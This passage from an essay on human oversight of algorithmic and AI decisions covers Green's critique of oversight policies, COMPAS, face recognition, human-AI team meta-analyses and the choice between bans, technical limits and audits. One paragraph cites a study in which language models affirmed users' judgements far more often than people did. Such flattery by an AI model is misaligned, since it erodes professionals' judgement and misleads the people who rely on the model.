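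These requirements assume that the company should be using the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules on human oversight encourage governments to skip the question of whether to use an algorithm at all. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, some require that people can override the algorithm, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human oversight.

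Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. Automation bias is part of the problem, but people also override algorithms in the wrong cases. US judges who use software to predict a defendant's risk often reject its advice to release someone, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's second argument is that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, when sentencing people, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it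 must not change any.

Oversight also gives leaders someone to blame. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the companies that sold the system had more control over that risk than the detective did.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that, in experiments, people really can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Some uses would be off limits altogether. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion:

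| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green's evidence comes largely from courts and police forces, and he acknowledges exceptions. For example, staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. His remedy could fail in the same way as human oversight, since a busy city council might approve a long technical report without reading it closely. But a public report at least gives critics something to challenge before anyone is hurt. If the drone company had to publish its test results and win the city's approval before moving to twenty drones per supervisor,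 it could not present the six remaining supervisors as proof of safety.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight of AI advice because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI when its advice would help them most. Himmelreich wants decision-makers who know this about themselves to commit in advance to following the AI. That makes sense only if the AI is better than they are at the difficult cases, which someone has to establish for each system.

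### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, combinations of people and AI beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone, by 0.35. If results follow a bell curve, the average combination would outperform about 70 per cent of people working alone, but only about 36 per cent of the stronger party's results alone.

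The comparison with the stronger party rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. It is also a demanding standard, since a company may not know in advance which party is stronger. The experiments varied greatly, and they measured outcomes such as speed, accuracy and creative quality rather than whether people catch rare, dangerous errors. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

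Still, two analyses of largely separate experiments agree, so a company should not assume that adding a person to a good machine will improve its decisions. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, for example, the human testers would have added almost nothing to what the software caught. How people and machines share the work seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and machines handled different parts of a task, as they did in the Swedish breast screening trial. That finding is only a correlation, but it counts against having a person repeat what the machine has done.

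### Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on accuracy

People might have good reasons to want an official to make a decision even if a machine were more accurate than any official. Green discusses several of these reasons in explaining why governments turned to human oversight.

One reason to involve a person is legitimacy. Courts and welfare offices owe part of their authority to their ability to fit general rules to individual circumstances, and an algorithm cannot decide that an unusual case deserves an exception. People affected by a decision also need to be able to contest it, but when the decision is automated, they often receive no notice and have no real way to inspect the reasons. Finally, people report that being judged by an algorithm feels dehumanising. Someone about to lose their benefits may reasonably want another person to hear their explanation, even if it does not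 change the outcome.

These reasons do not justify every kind of human check. An official who approves 300 refusals a day without reading them does not protect anyone's dignity. Contestability may not require a person in every decision either, as long as anyone can appeal to someone with the time and power to reverse it. The official's workload then grows with the number of appeals rather than decisions. But this leaves out people who do not know they can appeal, or cannot face doing so.

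Human decisions can also be less accurate than the machine's, in which case some people will suffer from errors the machine would have avoided. This harm is hard to justify for a drone landing, because a child's parents mainly want the drone not to hit the child. It is easier to justify when the company decides which streets will put up with drone noise, since residents can reasonably disagree about what is fair.

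### The people around the supervisor

In the June essay *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Banks argues that professionals develop expertise through dealing with other people, so their ability to oversee AI also depends on those relationships. The essay highlights the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

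AI can weaken the first of these. A confident risk score or a fluent answer may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Closer contact with developers could counter this, because professionals can help choose and correct data, monitor models and explain how the work is really done.

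The essay does not test whether better relationships lead overseers to catch more errors, but the theory fits some of the accidents and experiments. Uber's second operator did a separate job and also reminded the driver to pay attention. In the A350 simulator, a colleague's return exposed the wrong choice of airport.

It also shows a drawback of the drone company's plan that the fan-out formula leaves out. Six supervisors who are each busy for 40 minutes an hour have less time to ask each other about a strange picture than twelve who are busy for 20. The company could require a weekly discussion of difficult cases, have its developers sit in on shifts, and pass residents' complaints to the supervisors who handled the landings. It could then use seeded errors to test whether any of this helps.

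### Choosing between a person, a limit, an audit and a ban

A ban is the right response when a use would be wrong even if the machine worked perfectly. Green puts police face recognition in this category, because greater accuracy would make it a more powerful tool of surveillance. Others may disagree about that example, but better human oversight does not resolve an objection to the use itself.

Technical limits work better than adding a person when harm comes too fast for a person to prevent, or when a simple rule covers the danger. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard automatic braking might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. The lock on descent is a similar limit, though it also stops some deliveries that would have been safe.

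Audits are well suited to finding harms that no single decision reveals. A supervisor who approves one landing at a time cannot see that most of the flights pass over the same poor district. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing after the event from monitoring and steering an agent as it works. It also warns that an agent's small mistake can spread quickly through many systems. An audit would then come too late, so it is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage is hard to undo.

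A human check is worth adding when a person sees or knows something the machine does not, has time to act on it, and has shown in a realistic test that they catch enough errors. Human checks of doubtful gardens probably meet the first condition. The load ladder is meant to test whether they meet the other two at twenty drones per supervisor.

Adding a person also helps when someone deserves a hearing. If the company's software decides that a household's garden is unsuitable and stops its deliveries, the household should be able to ask a person to reconsider. The request should go to someone who has an afternoon to look into it, rather than to a supervisor with two minutes for each request.
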